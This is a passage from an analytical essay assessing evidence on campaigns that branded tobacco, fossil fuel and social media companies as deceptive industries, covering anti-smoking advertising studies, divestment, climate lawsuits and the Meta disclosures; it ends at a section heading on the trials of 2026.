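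The fall in youth smoking has other possible explanations. It began after a peak in the mid-1990s, before the national campaign existed. CrimeSolutions reports that youth smoking fell by 3.2 percent a year before the launch and by 6.8 percent a year afterwards, but higher prices could also explain the faster decline. In November 1998, the big manufacturers raised the price of a packet by 45 cents to pay for the settlement, and teenagers have little money.

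The design deals with these objections fairly well. A national price rise reaches markets with both heavy and light advertising, so it can't easily explain a difference between them. The researchers also controlled for each state's cigarette prices and tobacco control spending, and for local income and education. They could not rule out that the markets with more advertising were already changing faster for reasons nobody measured. Even if the estimate is right, 78 percent of the decline had other causes.

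Adjusting for price shrinks the estimated effect of at least one state campaign. According to the National Academies, Friend and Levy's re-examination of Massachusetts data put the campaign's effect at 6 percent in relative terms after that adjustment. In California the tax rise took effect more than a year before the first commercial, so comparing sales before and after is weak evidence of the advertising's effect. Florida's results are more encouraging. *Confirming 'truth'* (Niederdeppe, Farrelly and Haviland, 2004) found that by 2001 and 2002 Florida's teenagers smoked at substantially lower rates than teenagers elsewhere, although earlier studies had found comparable rates before the campaign.

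The best-known estimate of the "truth" campaign's effect comes from *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009), which estimated that the campaign kept about 450,000 people nationwide from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004. The study used a survey that interviewed the same 8,904 people every year from 1997, when they were 12 to 17, until 2004, so it could track who started smoking and when instead of comparing different pupils each year. An extra 10,000 rating points of advertising exposure was associated with a 20 percent lower risk of starting. Among 20-year-olds who had never smoked before, 6.8 percent started, and the model predicted that 8.5 percent would have done so without the campaign.

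That number counts people who would have tried a cigarette, many of whom would never have become regular smokers. People who cite it tend to leave out this distinction. For example, *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* describes the campaign as preventing more than 450,000 young people "from smoking".

The least favourable evidence on the campaign comes from a randomised experiment. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) describes a test in matched communities, nearly all of which had received little "truth" advertising. The communities that would get more were chosen at random, and the foundation raised advertising in two communities to at least the national average. This produced only modest differences in how many pupils knew the campaign, and no significant difference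 in smoking or related beliefs. With only seven communities, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so it doesn't prove that the advertising failed. It does mean that the case for "truth" rests on observational studies.

Davis and colleagues then compared individuals within those communities. Pupils who often remembered seeing "truth" had 25 percent lower odds of taking up smoking than those who rarely did. Pupils who often remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" had 76 percent higher odds of coming to think they would smoke soon, although they were no more likely to start. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because teenagers who already dislike smoking may pay more attention to commercials against it. Just under half of the 34,740 pupils completed all three rounds of the survey, and those who dropped out were more likely to be smokers. The researchers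 weighted the results to correct for this.

Later events also suggest that "truth" should not get too much of the credit. By 2009 its funding had fallen by more than half from its 2001 peak, but smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds kept falling, from 23 percent when the campaign began to 9 percent in 2013. Over the same period, Congress raised the federal tax by about 62 cents a packet and many states banned smoking in bars and restaurants. The campaign may have had a lasting effect on the teenagers who saw it, but higher prices and smoke-free laws probably contributed more to the decline after the first few years.

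A later review of 60 studies on industry denormalisation concluded that most pointed to lower smoking rates, fewer people starting and more smokers intending to quit. The reviewers did not combine the results into a single estimate, so the review does not show how large the effect is. The evaluations of the "truth" campaign are also not independent of one another, because they come largely from the same small group, which included the foundation's president and researchers at RTI, the institute it had hired to assess its work. The group published its methods, and CrimeSolutions judged the two main studies good enough for a rating of "promising", one step below its top grade of "effective".

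### Did people come to believe the companies lied?

A fall in smoking is only indirect evidence of a change in the companies' reputation. James Hersey and colleagues studied the steps between advertising against the industry and smoking behaviour, including whether young people believed that cigarette companies lie, cover up the harm and target teenagers. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* (Freedman, Nelson and Feldman, 2011) reviews this work and reports that exposure to campaigns against the industry was associated with slower progress from thinking about smoking to doing it. In the study by Davis and colleagues, teenagers at low risk of smoking who often saw the "truth" campaign had more than twice the odds of believing that cigarette companies try to get young people to start.

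By the early 2000s, even most adults who already smoked, a harder audience to persuade, distrusted tobacco companies. Hammond, Fong and colleagues (2006), in *Tobacco Denormalization and Industry Beliefs Among Smokers from Four Countries*, surveyed 9,058 smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia at the end of 2002 and interviewed three quarters of them again about eight months later. Seventy-six percent disagreed that tobacco companies can be trusted to tell the truth.

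The same smokers were much less willing to hold the companies responsible. Only 45 percent agreed that tobacco companies should take responsibility for the harm caused by smoking, and 47 percent disagreed. Many evidently thought that the companies had lied but that smokers were still to blame, which is roughly what the Cipollone jury had decided 14 years earlier. The smokers were also split on whether the companies had played down second-hand smoke, with 47 percent agreeing that they had and 43 percent disagreeing.

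Smokers' anger at the tobacco industry was a weak predictor of whether they would quit. At the first interview, the third of smokers most hostile to the companies had nearly twice the odds of planning to quit as the least hostile third. When the researchers called back, 9 percent had stopped smoking, but early hostility did not predict which smokers had. Those whose hostility had grown since the first interview were more likely to have stopped. Anger may help people quit, or people who have quit may find it easier to be angry.

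### The stigma that fell on smokers

Feeling social disapproval did predict quitting in Hammond's survey. Smokers who felt it most had 36 percent higher odds of having quit eight months later than those who felt it least. This is awkward for campaigners who want to blame the industry and spare its customers, because the survey has better evidence for social pressure on smokers than for blaming the industry.

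The Non-Smokers' Rights Association argued that the word "denormalisation" should apply only to the industry, which it compared to the mosquito in a malaria epidemic, and that campaigners should stop preaching to individuals. It accused the companies of deliberately blurring the distinction between campaigns against the industry and campaigns against smoking so that they could pose as defenders of smokers under attack. It said Canadian governments blurred the distinction too, because they found it easier to campaign against smoking than against a legal business.

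Smokers themselves took much of the blame. Laws that send smokers outdoors also put them on display, and in interviews some compare this to standing in a pillory. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?* (Sæbø and Lund, 2024) reports that 59.1 percent of Norwegians surveyed in 2011 and 2013 agreed that most people think less of a person who smokes. The question was about other people's opinions, so the figure may overstate how many Norwegians actually look down on smokers. Smokers who were planning to quit were the most likely to agree.

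The stigma of smoking is heaviest for people who have tried to quit and failed, and for those who already face stigma for another reason. Smoking in rich countries is now concentrated among poorer and less educated people, and in Norway better-off respondents were more likely to say that the public looks down on smokers. The campaign against the industry may not have caused this stigma, since smoke-free laws, health warnings and the falling number of smokers would probably have produced it anyway. But portraying smokers as victims of deception has not protected them from contempt, and people who keep smoking now that the deception is widely known may get less sympathy than earlier smokers did.

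### Tobacco and nicotine firms in 2025 and 2026

American regulators still want to restrict cigarettes, but they are willing to authorise the companies' newer products. On 15 January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to cut the nicotine in cigarettes to a level too low to sustain addiction. The next day it authorised the sale of 20 versions of Zyn, a nicotine pouch sold by a subsidiary of Philip Morris International, after deciding that the benefit to adults who switched from cigarettes outweighed the risk to young people. In July it authorised e-cigarettes made by Juul, which it had ordered off the market three years earlier. The nicotine limit had still not taken effect in October 2026.

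These decisions treat a nicotine company as a seller whose products should be judged one at a time on the evidence. Other official bodies still treat the industry itself as suspect. More than 180 governments belong to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires them to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Until mid-2025, American shops had to display the corrections Judge Kessler ordered.

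Public opinion of the companies is harder to establish. The Norwegian and four-country surveys are more than ten years old and date from a time when most people thought of tobacco companies as cigarette companies. In the Chinese study published in 2025, adolescents ranked Philip Morris's old commercial among the least effective they saw, but this does not show what they think of the company. Someone who started on fruit-flavoured vapes and has never bought a cigarette may see the seller as an ordinary consumer brand and know the seven chief executives only from an old clip, if at all.

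## Did calling fossil fuel companies a rogue industry change opinion?

Climate campaigners could hardly tell people to stop heating their homes the way tobacco campaigners could tell them to stop buying cigarettes. Until about 2012, most climate campaigners described warming as a problem that everybody had caused and did not treat fossil fuel companies as the main culprit. They asked governments to sign treaties and households to drive smaller cars.

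That approach suffered two setbacks in 2009, when an American climate bill stalled in Congress and the Copenhagen talks on a global treaty collapsed. Bill McKibben, an American writer who had published an early popular book on global warming in 1989 and later founded the campaign group 350.org, decided that better evidence would not have helped. According to Christianity Today's *Who's Radical?* (2014), he concluded that the industry's money would always get more attention from politicians than scientific papers would. ExxonMobil alone made a profit of $44 billion in 2012.

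### Three numbers and an enemy

McKibben's argument, published in *Rolling Stone* in the summer of 2012, rests on three numbers, which the Center for Global Development's *Terrifying New Math and Old Politics* (2012) sets out. Governments had agreed to limit warming to 2 degrees Celsius. For a reasonable hope of staying under that limit, people could emit at most another 565 gigatons (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide by 2050. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in producers' proven reserves would release 2,795 gigatons.

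The producers held nearly five times as much fuel as the world could safely burn, so about four fifths of it would have to stay in the ground. In Living on Earth's *Global Warming’s Terrifying New Math* (2012), a radio interview about the article, McKibben valued the fuel that would have to stay there at about $20 trillion. The world was then emitting about 30 gigatons a year, and more each year, so he expected people to use up the safe limit of 565 gigatons in 16 or 17 years.

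An oil company tries to find at least as much oil each year as it sells, because investors value it partly by its reserves. Once there is a ceiling on how much fuel the world can burn, companies that plan to sell all their reserves are planning to exceed it, even though most people would call replacing those reserves sound management. McKibben could make this case using only the reserves that companies reported to their shareholders, whereas the Nye Committee had needed salesmen's letters about bribes and wars. He compared the ceiling to the six beers a man his size could drink over an evening and end up close to the legal limit for driving, and the industry's reserves to three 12-packs on the table.

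The 2,795-gigaton total is less damning for any one company, because each could say that its own reserves were part of the fifth that people could safely burn. Much of the fuel belonged to countries such as Kuwait and Venezuela. McKibben counted them because they behave like fossil fuel companies, but they don't depend on American shareholders.

He nonetheless called the companies "a rogue industry, reckless like no other force on Earth". The label was partly a judgement and partly a way to recruit. An Edinburgh University activist told Ferns, Lambert and Günther (2021), in *The Analogical Construction of Stigma as a Moral Dualism*, that people "need someone to blame". If they think warming is their own fault, the activist said, they will drive less and recycle more, but they won't put up a fight. Blaming the industry gave students something they could picket, either a company or a university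 that owned shares in one. This was one answer to the problem Benford had found among nuclear disarmament campaigners, who felt more helpless the more they stressed the threat.

### What campaigners took from apartheid and tobacco

350.org and student groups asked universities, churches and pension funds to divest, or sell their holdings in fossil fuel companies. They argued that if wrecking the climate is wrong, so is profiting from the wreckage. They did not expect divestment to bankrupt the companies, but they hoped that each institution that sold its shares would add to the industry's disgrace.

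Ferns and colleagues read 342 texts by activists and 648 press articles, and interviewed 13 people, eight of them activists. They found that campaigners relied mainly on two comparisons. Campaigners compared themselves to the opponents of apartheid, who in the 1980s had pressed colleges to sell shares in companies doing business in South Africa. This gave students the standing of people whom nearly everybody now thinks were right. They also compared the industry to tobacco companies, which linked oil executives to a group most people already distrusted. At Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, one of the first student groups reminded the college in 2012 that it had divested over apartheid, and argued that it now faced a similar injustice.

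The comparison with apartheid is weaker than it looks. McKibben himself told Living on Earth that the fossil fuel campaign was harder because "all of us are beneficiaries of the fossil fuel system". Few American students in 1985 had benefited from apartheid in any way they would notice. The psychologist Adam Corner, then at the charity Climate Outreach, argued in *Why demonising support for fossil fuels could backfire on campaigners* (2015) that the earlier divestment campaign drew its force from an existing broad agreement that racism was wrong.

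It is hard to tell how far the public accepted the comparisons. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary of research by Ferns and colleagues quotes the claim that the apartheid analogy convinced the public of the activists' morality. But the researchers studied what activists, journalists, investors and officials wrote, and did not poll the public. In *The Production of Stigma*, a 2015 blog post, a critic at Swarthmore called the belief that it would stigmatise the industry "the central weakness" of the case for divestment. The critic also observed that supporters often drifted from this claim to talking about keeping the college's hands clean or pushing down share prices.

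### "Exxon Knew"

In 2015 journalists at Inside Climate News and the *Los Angeles Times* added a charge of lying to the case based on the three numbers, when they published accounts of Exxon's internal research. Exxon's own scientists had warned managers from the late 1970s that burning fossil fuels would heat the planet, and the company later helped fund groups that cast doubt on the science. Campaigners turned the reports into a slogan, "Exxon Knew". Exxon replied that the journalists had picked out a few documents and that its scientists had published their work openly.

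The charge of deception helps campaigners with the problem that everybody uses the product. A driver who bought petrol in 1995 did so while the industry was telling her that the science was unsettled, much as cigarette companies told smokers in 1960 that nobody had proved the link with cancer. The deception also partly explains why governments did so little. But the charge leads to a milder remedy than the argument from the numbers. If selling their reserves is wrong, companies have to stop, whereas companies that lied owe damages and can go on drilling.

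Lawyers have mostly taken the second course. According to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court hears bid to shut the door on climate suits*, cities, states and tribes have filed about 40 similar suits, which their lawyers modelled on the cases against tobacco and opioid companies. In one of them, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, accuse ExxonMobil and Suncor of knowingly altering the climate while concealing the danger. The companies say such suits amount to an enormous carbon tax that could bankrupt the energy industry.

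### What changed in the press and the boardroom

The best-known evidence that the campaign worked comes from the management scholars Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who summarised their research in Resilience's *How Bill McKibben's Radical Idea of Fossil-Fuel Divestment Transformed the Climate Debate* (2017). They used software to map the topics in 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015, looking for a radical flank effect, which is the change that a movement's extreme wing makes to the standing of its moderates. The effect can hurt moderates, as when people judge every environmentalist by the few who drive spikes into trees to stop loggers. It can also help them. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who introduced the term in 1984, argued that Malcolm X made Martin Luther King look moderate to white Americans.

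Schifeling and Hoffman found that divestment spread quickly as a topic, and that carbon taxes and carbon budgets, which had been marginal ideas, became more prominent in the debate. Business magazines started to discuss "stranded assets", meaning reserves that would lose their value if governments enforced a limit on emissions. By then investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England were making a version of McKibben's argument that did not cast the industry as a villain. More extreme attacks, such as Naomi Klein's call to "shred capitalism", had much less influence on the coverage.

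The pattern fits a radical flank effect, but it has other explanations. Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and governments were preparing for the 2015 Paris climate conference, so financial journalists had plenty of reasons to write about the risks of owning oil. The idea of unburnable reserves started among financiers, and McKibben told Living on Earth that he owed his numbers to "financial analysts and accountant-types in the UK". In University of Michigan News' *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman says that few journalists had been writing about stranded assets or cap-and-trade before McKibben's ideas reached the news. That is hard to accept for cap-and-trade, a system of tradable permits to pollute, because it was central to the bill Congress debated in 2009. McKibben probably brought the idea of stranded assets to a much larger audience than the analysts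 would have reached, but the researchers credit him with more than that.

University managers also adopted the financial framing. In *Framing divestment*, Dordi, Krueger and colleagues (2025) analysed 113,638 sentences from 3,474 news articles on divestment in higher education, published from January 2012 to June 2021. Sentences that mentioned students were more likely to contain moral words, while those that mentioned university leaders were more likely to contain financial ones. Leaders also tended to appear alongside "responsible investing" and carbon neutrality, which several universities offered in place of divestment. McGill's board turned down divestment and promised instead to cut the university's carbon footprint by 58 percent by 2025. At Guelph, also in Canada, campaigners had made the moral argument for years. When the university agreed to divest in 2020, after oil prices had plunged,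 the campaigners said that the economic argument had been the most persuasive.

The contrast is smaller than it sounds. Among sentences with either kind of word, 72 percent of those about students were moral, compared with 61 percent of those about leaders. The method also overstates the share of moral sentences, because the researchers counted "climate" and "health" as moral words. A sentence about climate risk to an endowment would count as both kinds.

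By 2020, according to Ferns and colleagues, more than 1,000 institutions with total assets of over $14 trillion had made some commitment to divest. Fossil fuel shares were a small part of those assets. Dordi and colleagues cite studies in which divestment announcements affected the price of fossil fuel shares, while Schifeling and Hoffman found little effect on the stocks of the big companies over five years. Both findings can be true, since a price can dip on the day of an announcement and recover once other investors buy the shares.

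Production did not fall either. American companies pumped record amounts of crude oil in 2023 and 2024, and Dordi and colleagues note that global emissions have kept rising. Even if emissions had stayed at the 30 gigatons a year that McKibben quoted, the world would have used about 420 gigatons of his 565-gigaton budget by the summer of 2026. Protesters helped stop some projects, most notably the Keystone XL pipeline from Canada, whose permit President Biden cancelled in 2021. The oil it would have carried could still reach buyers by other routes.

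### What the public thinks of oil companies

Americans disliked oil companies before McKibben wrote about them, and no pollster seems to have tracked whether people consider the industry rogue. The nearest regular measure is Gallup's question about whether people view each industry positively or negatively. In 2022, when petrol was expensive, 62 percent viewed oil and gas negatively, according to The Washington Times (2022). By August 2025 the industry's positive rating had risen eight points in a year, and Republicans rated it 34 points higher than Democrats did, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. Gallup notes that people tend to rate industries in general more highly when their own party holds the White House. If a long campaign of stigma had changed opinion, the ratings should have moved more steadily.

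Views of fossil fuels have moved in the industry's favour. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 57 percent of Americans wanted the country to prioritise renewable energy over fossil fuels, down from 79 percent in 2020. Republicans account for most of the change. In 2020, 65 percent of them put renewables first, but by March 2026, 71 percent put fossil fuels first. Among Democrats, 83 percent still preferred renewables. Pew's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) found a similar partisan gap, with 68 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans saying that climate change was harming people in the United States a great deal or quite a bit.

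The parties come much closer together when pollsters ask about the companies' liability. Common Dreams' *75% of Likely US Voters Oppose Giving Big Oil Immunity* describes a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, published around the start of October 2026. In it, 83 percent of Democrats, 76 percent of independents and 67 percent of Republicans opposed a law to protect fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits. Overall opposition was 75 percent, up from 65 percent in May. But the wording pushes people towards that answer. It described the law as immunity from paying for damages the companies "have caused by worsening climate change", which presents their guilt as fact, and few people like legal immunity for big companies of any kind.

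Still, if both polls are roughly right, about a third of Republicans or more must want the country to prioritize fossil fuels and also want fossil fuel companies to be held accountable in court. That makes sense if people judge the companies separately from their product. It would also mean that campaigners have a larger audience when they accuse the companies of deception than when they demand that oil stay in the ground.

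Climate change is a low priority for American voters. In a spring 2026 Data for Progress poll of 1,167 likely voters, conducted for Grist's *Most voters believe climate change threatens the American Dream*, 58 percent said that climate change would make the American Dream harder to achieve or keep, but 2 percent named it as the greatest threat to that dream today. More than half named the cost of living. Truthout's *Voters Say Climate Crisis Is Causing Utility Bills to Go Up* reports that a quarter of registered voters surveyed by Yale researchers in 2026 would vote only for a candidate who favours using less fossil fuel. Their other answers don't show how many would still do so if the candidate also promised higher petrol prices.

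### A randomised trial in Britain

None of these polls can show whether an accusation against oil companies changes minds, but a British experiment comes closer. Persuasion UK's *What messages might Reform be vulnerable to?* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers divided 6,000 adults into a control group and five groups that each saw one message against Reform UK, the right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage. The messages covered the party's approach to asylum, its denial of climate science, Farage's support for privatising parts of the health service, his closeness to Donald Trump, and the party's donors.

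According to DeSmog's *Exposing Reform’s Oil Ties Significantly Reduces Party Support, New Research Finds*, only the message about donors significantly reduced people's willingness to vote for Reform. It told them that between the 2019 and 2024 elections the party had raised £2.3 million, 92 percent of its funding, from fossil fuel interests and people who deny climate science. The message about climate denial alone had no such effect.

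This suggests that oil money can hurt a politician in Britain, at least for a few minutes. It is weak evidence that McKibben's frame caused the harm. Steve Akehurst, who ran the trial, thought the message worked because it tapped into cynicism about politicians and hostility to big business. A party that took nearly all its money from bankers or casino owners might have suffered just as much. The trial also measured support for a party, not opinions of oil companies. DeSmog, a news site that investigates the fossil fuel lobby, supplied the donation figures and then reported the result, so it had an interest in the outcome. With about 1,000 people in each group, the trial could have missed real effects of a few points from the weaker messages.

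### Users, neighbours and oil workers

Corner's 2015 essay raises the most serious objection to the frame. Almost everybody pays an energy bill, he wrote, so our own money keeps the industry going. Most people have no alternative, so they aren't hypocrites, but they are complicit, and it is hard to ruin a company's reputation among people who are tied to it. Climate Outreach's research with young people and for a coalition of climate charities found that people tended to resist a simple division between "us", the opponents of fossil fuels, and "them", the power companies. Corner feared that many would feel closer to "them". The companies encourage that feeling when they point out how much modern life and the escape from poverty depend on cheap fuel.

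McKibben replied that users and companies behave differently. He agreed with Living on Earth that people should take shorter showers and drive smaller cars, but he faulted the companies for spending money on politicians to keep their special breaks, including the freedom to "pour their waste out for free". Commuters who have no bus service did not cause its absence. In *'Keep it in the ground'* (2018), the political theorist Fergus Green argued that most people see warming as an accidental result of what billions of people do every day, which leaves nobody to be angry with, whereas a mine or a company gives their anger a target.

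The reply to the charge of complicity works better for lobbying and deception than for the three numbers. A company that lobbied against railways or paid for false science did something its customers did not do, whereas a company that only plans to sell its reserves is relying on customers who plan to buy them. Campaigners who want to escape the charge therefore have more reason to talk about what Exxon knew than about gigatons.

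Another worry is that naming an enemy divides people. The Tyee's *Bill McKibben Climate Change Fight* (2013) reported that, early in McKibben's campaign, roughly half of North Americans did not accept that humans were heating the planet, and that he was not concerned about "too much polarization". He thought that the companies' influence was the obstacle and that only a louder movement could overcome it. Schifeling and Hoffman argue that an indirect approach suits a polarised issue because it lets companies and politicians change their minds without giving in to the activists. Republicans have turned against renewable energy since the campaign began, but 65 percent of them still preferred it in 2020, eight years after the *Rolling Stone* article, so the campaign is an unlikely cause. High petrol prices, Biden's climate policies and Trump's attacks on wind power are more obvious reasons for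 the change after 2020.

People whose wages come from oil or coal have the most to lose when campaigners call their employer an enemy. McKibben aimed his criticism at executives and shareholders, but a driller can easily hear it as an attack on his own work, and politicians in producing states act as if drillers do. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas in 2026, accepts climate science and supports renewable energy, yet Common Dreams' *What the 2026 Election Could Mean for the Climate Crisis* (2026) criticizes him for defending the state's fossil fuel industry and taking no clear position on making polluters pay. Green responds that producing regions also contain many of the industry's victims, since people who live beside mines, pipelines and power stations are exposed to dust and polluted water. That can make local opposition to a particular project fierce, but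 the same people may not want the industry to close. Corner's research concerned customers more than workers, so neither side has much evidence about how people in oil towns respond to the word "rogue".

Corner and Green agree that the frame energised activists. Corner called divestment a "shot in the arm" for a movement that had failed to find anything exciting to say about treaty negotiations, because students could win the fight on each campus. Green credits divestment with bringing many young people into climate politics.

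### Petrol prices and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran's response shut down about a fifth of the world's oil trade. American petrol rose by about a dollar, to $4 a gallon. High prices normally bring accusations of profiteering against oil companies, but this time the public had a more obvious culprit. Newsmax's *Americans Blame Trump for Gas Price Surge in Midterm Election Year* (2026) reports that in an April Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 percent of registered voters, including 55 percent of Republicans, said President Trump bore at least a fair amount of responsibility for the increase. Some of them may also have blamed the companies. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that by early October, 74 percent of Americans were very concerned about petrol and energy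 prices, up from 43 percent in January.

Climate groups adapted their message. Before the midterm elections they talked mostly about energy bills and promoted wind and solar power as the cheaper choice, according to Grist. That argument is about the product and doesn't require casting oil companies as villains. McKibben has also become less prominent. He published between two and six articles in the *New York Times* every year from 2015 to 2021. The New Atlantis' *How Bill McKibben Lost the Plot*, an unfriendly review, says his latest book "reads like the end of an era".

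State legislators have kept more of the accusation against fossil fuel companies. In 2024 Vermont and New York passed "climate superfund" laws, which make the companies pay towards the cost of climate damage. Brown University researchers collected more than 4,000 lobbying and testimony positions on similar bills in 12 states and found about three in favour for each one against, according to Truthout's *The Public Supports Climate Superfund Bills. The Oil Lobby Is Tanking Them*. People who testify are not a representative sample of the public. Despite the majority in favour, Oregon's bills died in committee in 2025 and 2026, which the researchers attribute to industry lobbying out of public view. In September 2026 a federal judge struck down New York's law.

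The companies evidently see the lawsuits as a serious threat. The American Petroleum Institute, their main lobby group, called stopping the suits a top priority for 2026. In April Republicans in Congress introduced a bill that would dismiss the pending cases and overturn the superfund laws. It failed to get out of a House committee in September, though it could return after the elections.

State courts are divided over climate suits against fossil fuel companies. Maryland's highest court dismissed three in 2026 because it thought local governments were using state law to regulate conduct around the world, according to the National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court*. Colorado's highest court had let Boulder's case proceed in 2025, and the US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026. Justice Elena Kagan called the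 climate suits "Chapter 3" after tobacco and opioids, as Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026) reports. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said that earlier rulings had made pollution across state lines a matter for federal law, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The justices are deciding whether a state court may hear the case, not whether Exxon deceived anyone. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn, so they could split four to four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place and allow Boulder's lawyers to take the deception claim to trial.

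## What did social media's "Big Tobacco moment" achieve?

Justice Kagan could have added social media to her list of tobacco and its successors. By the time she spoke, states had won a promise of up to $17 billion from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, while Boulder's lawyers were still arguing about which court could hear their case.

The comparison with tobacco took hold in autumn 2021. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (the company renamed itself Meta that October), had copied thousands of pages of internal documents and given them to the *Wall Street Journal*. On a 2019 slide, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls struggling with the problem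 said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s as Connecticut's attorney general, and he said that the technology industry now faced its own Big Tobacco moment. Haugen also mentioned tobacco, but alongside opioids and cars without seat belts. The seat belt comparison was closer to what she wanted, since it suggests a useful product with a fault that a regulator can make the manufacturer fix. She asked for a federal regulator and access to the company's data, and she opposed breaking the company up.

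### Where the comparison fits

The closest match between social media and tobacco is in the companies' internal documents. Like the tobacco companies, Facebook studied its customers and told the public less than it found. The customers were young, and the company had an interest in keeping them. Before the states' case against Meta came to trial, the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) accused the company of designing a dangerous product for young users, knowing it was dangerous and lying about it, much like the accusations against cigarette makers.

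The charge of addictive design works as it did for nicotine, by weakening the excuse that customers chose to use the product. It may be stronger here, since some plaintiffs started using the apps before they were ten. Former employees have supplied much of the evidence. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had put profit ahead of safety when designing its products. He pointed out that Meta earns nothing from a user who puts the app down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

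### Where it doesn't

The evidence that social media causes harm is much weaker than the evidence against smoking. Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely as nonsmokers to get lung cancer. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it thought particular features could harm some of them. Seven weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the Senate that scientists had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health. Campaigners likened his testimony to that of the seven tobacco executives in 1994, but those executives were contradicting the Surgeon General, while Zuckerberg was roughly in line with the Academies. At the same hearing he apologised to parents whose children had died or come to harm.

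American law also protects social media companies in ways it never protected cigarette makers. Section 230 of a 1996 statute shields websites from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment limits how governments can regulate the way a company selects and arranges speech.

People also like social media. In a Pew Research Center survey in late 2024, 74 percent of American teenagers said that it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Forty-eight percent said it had a mostly negative effect on people their age, up from 32 percent in 2022, but only 14 percent said this of themselves. Campaigners can win agreement from teenagers who think social media mainly harms others, but will find it harder to persuade them to close their own accounts.

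### Meta's business and the public's opinion

Haugen's disclosures did little visible damage to Meta's business. Its revenue rose from $118 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2025. The number of people using at least one of its apps each day rose from about 2.8 billion in late 2021 to about 3.5 billion in September 2025.

The share price did fall by nearly three quarters between the hearing and November 2022, but investors were mostly worried about Apple's new limits on tracking people for advertising, competition from TikTok and Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. The price later recovered, and by October 2026 the company was worth nearly $2 trillion, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026), about twice its value when Haugen testified.

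Public support for regulating technology companies fell at first. Pew found that 56 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of major technology companies in April 2021, five months before the first stories. The figure was 44 percent a year later and 51 percent in early 2024. The question also covers companies such as Amazon and Apple, and the 2021 figure may have been unusually high because it came soon after the attack on the Capitol and Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. Still, the fall is evidence against the claim that Haugen turned the public against the industry. The share who thought social media companies had too much power in politics rose slightly, from 72 percent in 2020 to 78 percent in 2024, but most people already held that view before she came forward.

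### Congress and the states

Blumenthal and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Civil liberties groups warned that companies would respond by removing lawful material, and some feared this would particularly harm gay and transgender teenagers. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, and the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025.

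In the spring of 2024, Congress took only about six weeks to pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Supporters argued mainly from national security and cast the Chinese government as the villain. The charge that American companies were harming children did not win comparable majorities in both chambers.

State legislators did more, but judges blocked much of what they passed. California passed a law in 2022 requiring online services to consider children's interests when designing their products, and a federal judge blocked it in 2023 and again in 2025. Federal judges also struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for accounts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged all of these laws, chiefly on free speech grounds.

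Courts became somewhat more receptive to state laws regulating social media in the second half of 2025. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age verification law while the case against it continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Appeals courts allowed Florida to enforce most of its restrictions on young teenagers' accounts and upheld much of California's law on addictive feeds. By the end of the year, California, Minnesota and New York had also passed laws requiring warnings on social media, the remedy most obviously borrowed from cigarette regulation.

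### Australia and the age limit of 16

Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The law punishes neither children nor their parents. It first covered platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, and within about five weeks the government said companies had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts. That number doesn't show how many children opened new accounts with a false age or moved to apps the law did not cover.

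Other governments followed. Malaysia announced an age limit of 16, and Denmark's parties agreed on 15. In early 2026, France's National Assembly voted for 15 and Spain's prime minister promised 16.

Haugen probably deserves little of the credit for this. The Australian push began with Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose wife had been reading *The Anxious Generation*. The 2024 book, by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among the young. An age limit also implies a milder judgement than the tobacco comparison does, since alcohol has one too and few people think of distillers as rogues.

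### The trials of 2026

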